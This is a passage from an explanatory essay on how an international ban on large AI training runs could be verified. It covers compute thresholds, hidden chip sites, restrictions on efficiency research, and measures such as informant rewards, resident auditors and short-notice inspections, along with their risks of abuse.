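Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed proposals to ban training above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. To enforce the highest limit, overseers would need to find sites with more than 300,000 chips, which would be very hard to hide, but the lowest would require them to find sites indistinguishable from ordinary buildings in satellite images.

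An agreement would also have to lower its limit on computation over time, because better methods keep reducing the amount needed to train a dangerous model. Astral Codex Ten argues that once ordinary university equipment can train a dangerous AI, governments that don't trust each other can no longer rely on an agreement, because anyone could be hiding a few computers.

Governments could try to slow this trend by restricting the research that makes training cheaper, but finding forbidden experiments by looking for chips would be extremely difficult. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a study of the new methods behind two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those methods with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or about 10^21 FLOP, which eight H100s can perform in less than four days.

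Some ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret group would sometimes need more computing power to learn which of its discoveries mattered. If it tried to use a large, monitored cluster, overseers would have another chance to notice it by checking training there for undeclared methods. These checks would not reveal tests on the group's own hidden chips.

The number of people who could do this research is much smaller than the number of buildings that could house eight chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* puts it at perhaps tens of thousands, although the answer ranges from thousands to tens of millions depending on which skills count. The paper lists 28 possible measures, many of which would monitor these people or the organisations that employ them:

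- **Rewards for informants:** The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI programme could also offer asylum to informants and their families.
- **Resident auditors:** The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Auditors could work inside AI companies in a similar way.
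- **Searches at short notice:** The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection of any site in another member state, with no right of refusal. No member has ever used this power.
- **Automated code review:** Software could check companies' code for forbidden research and show inspectors only the suspicious parts.

Human sources could also help an overseer who has no idea where to look. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that AI will make human spies more important by flooding other channels with noise and disinformation. The article is about espionage in general, and the CIA has an interest in its conclusion. Still, insiders exposed several of the programmes described earlier, including Biopreparat, when technical methods had produced only suspicion.

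Monitoring researchers, unlike monitoring chips, would give a government powers it could also use to harass critics or suppress legitimate science. The forbidden work would also be hard to define, since an experiment that makes a medical model cheaper to train might do the same for a dangerous one. Rewarding and protecting informants carries less risk of abuse than installing software that records what researchers do on their computers.

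Watching researchers would also achieve less if AI systems replaced most of them. Overseers would then have to search for chips again, in clusters much smaller than satellites can reliably find.
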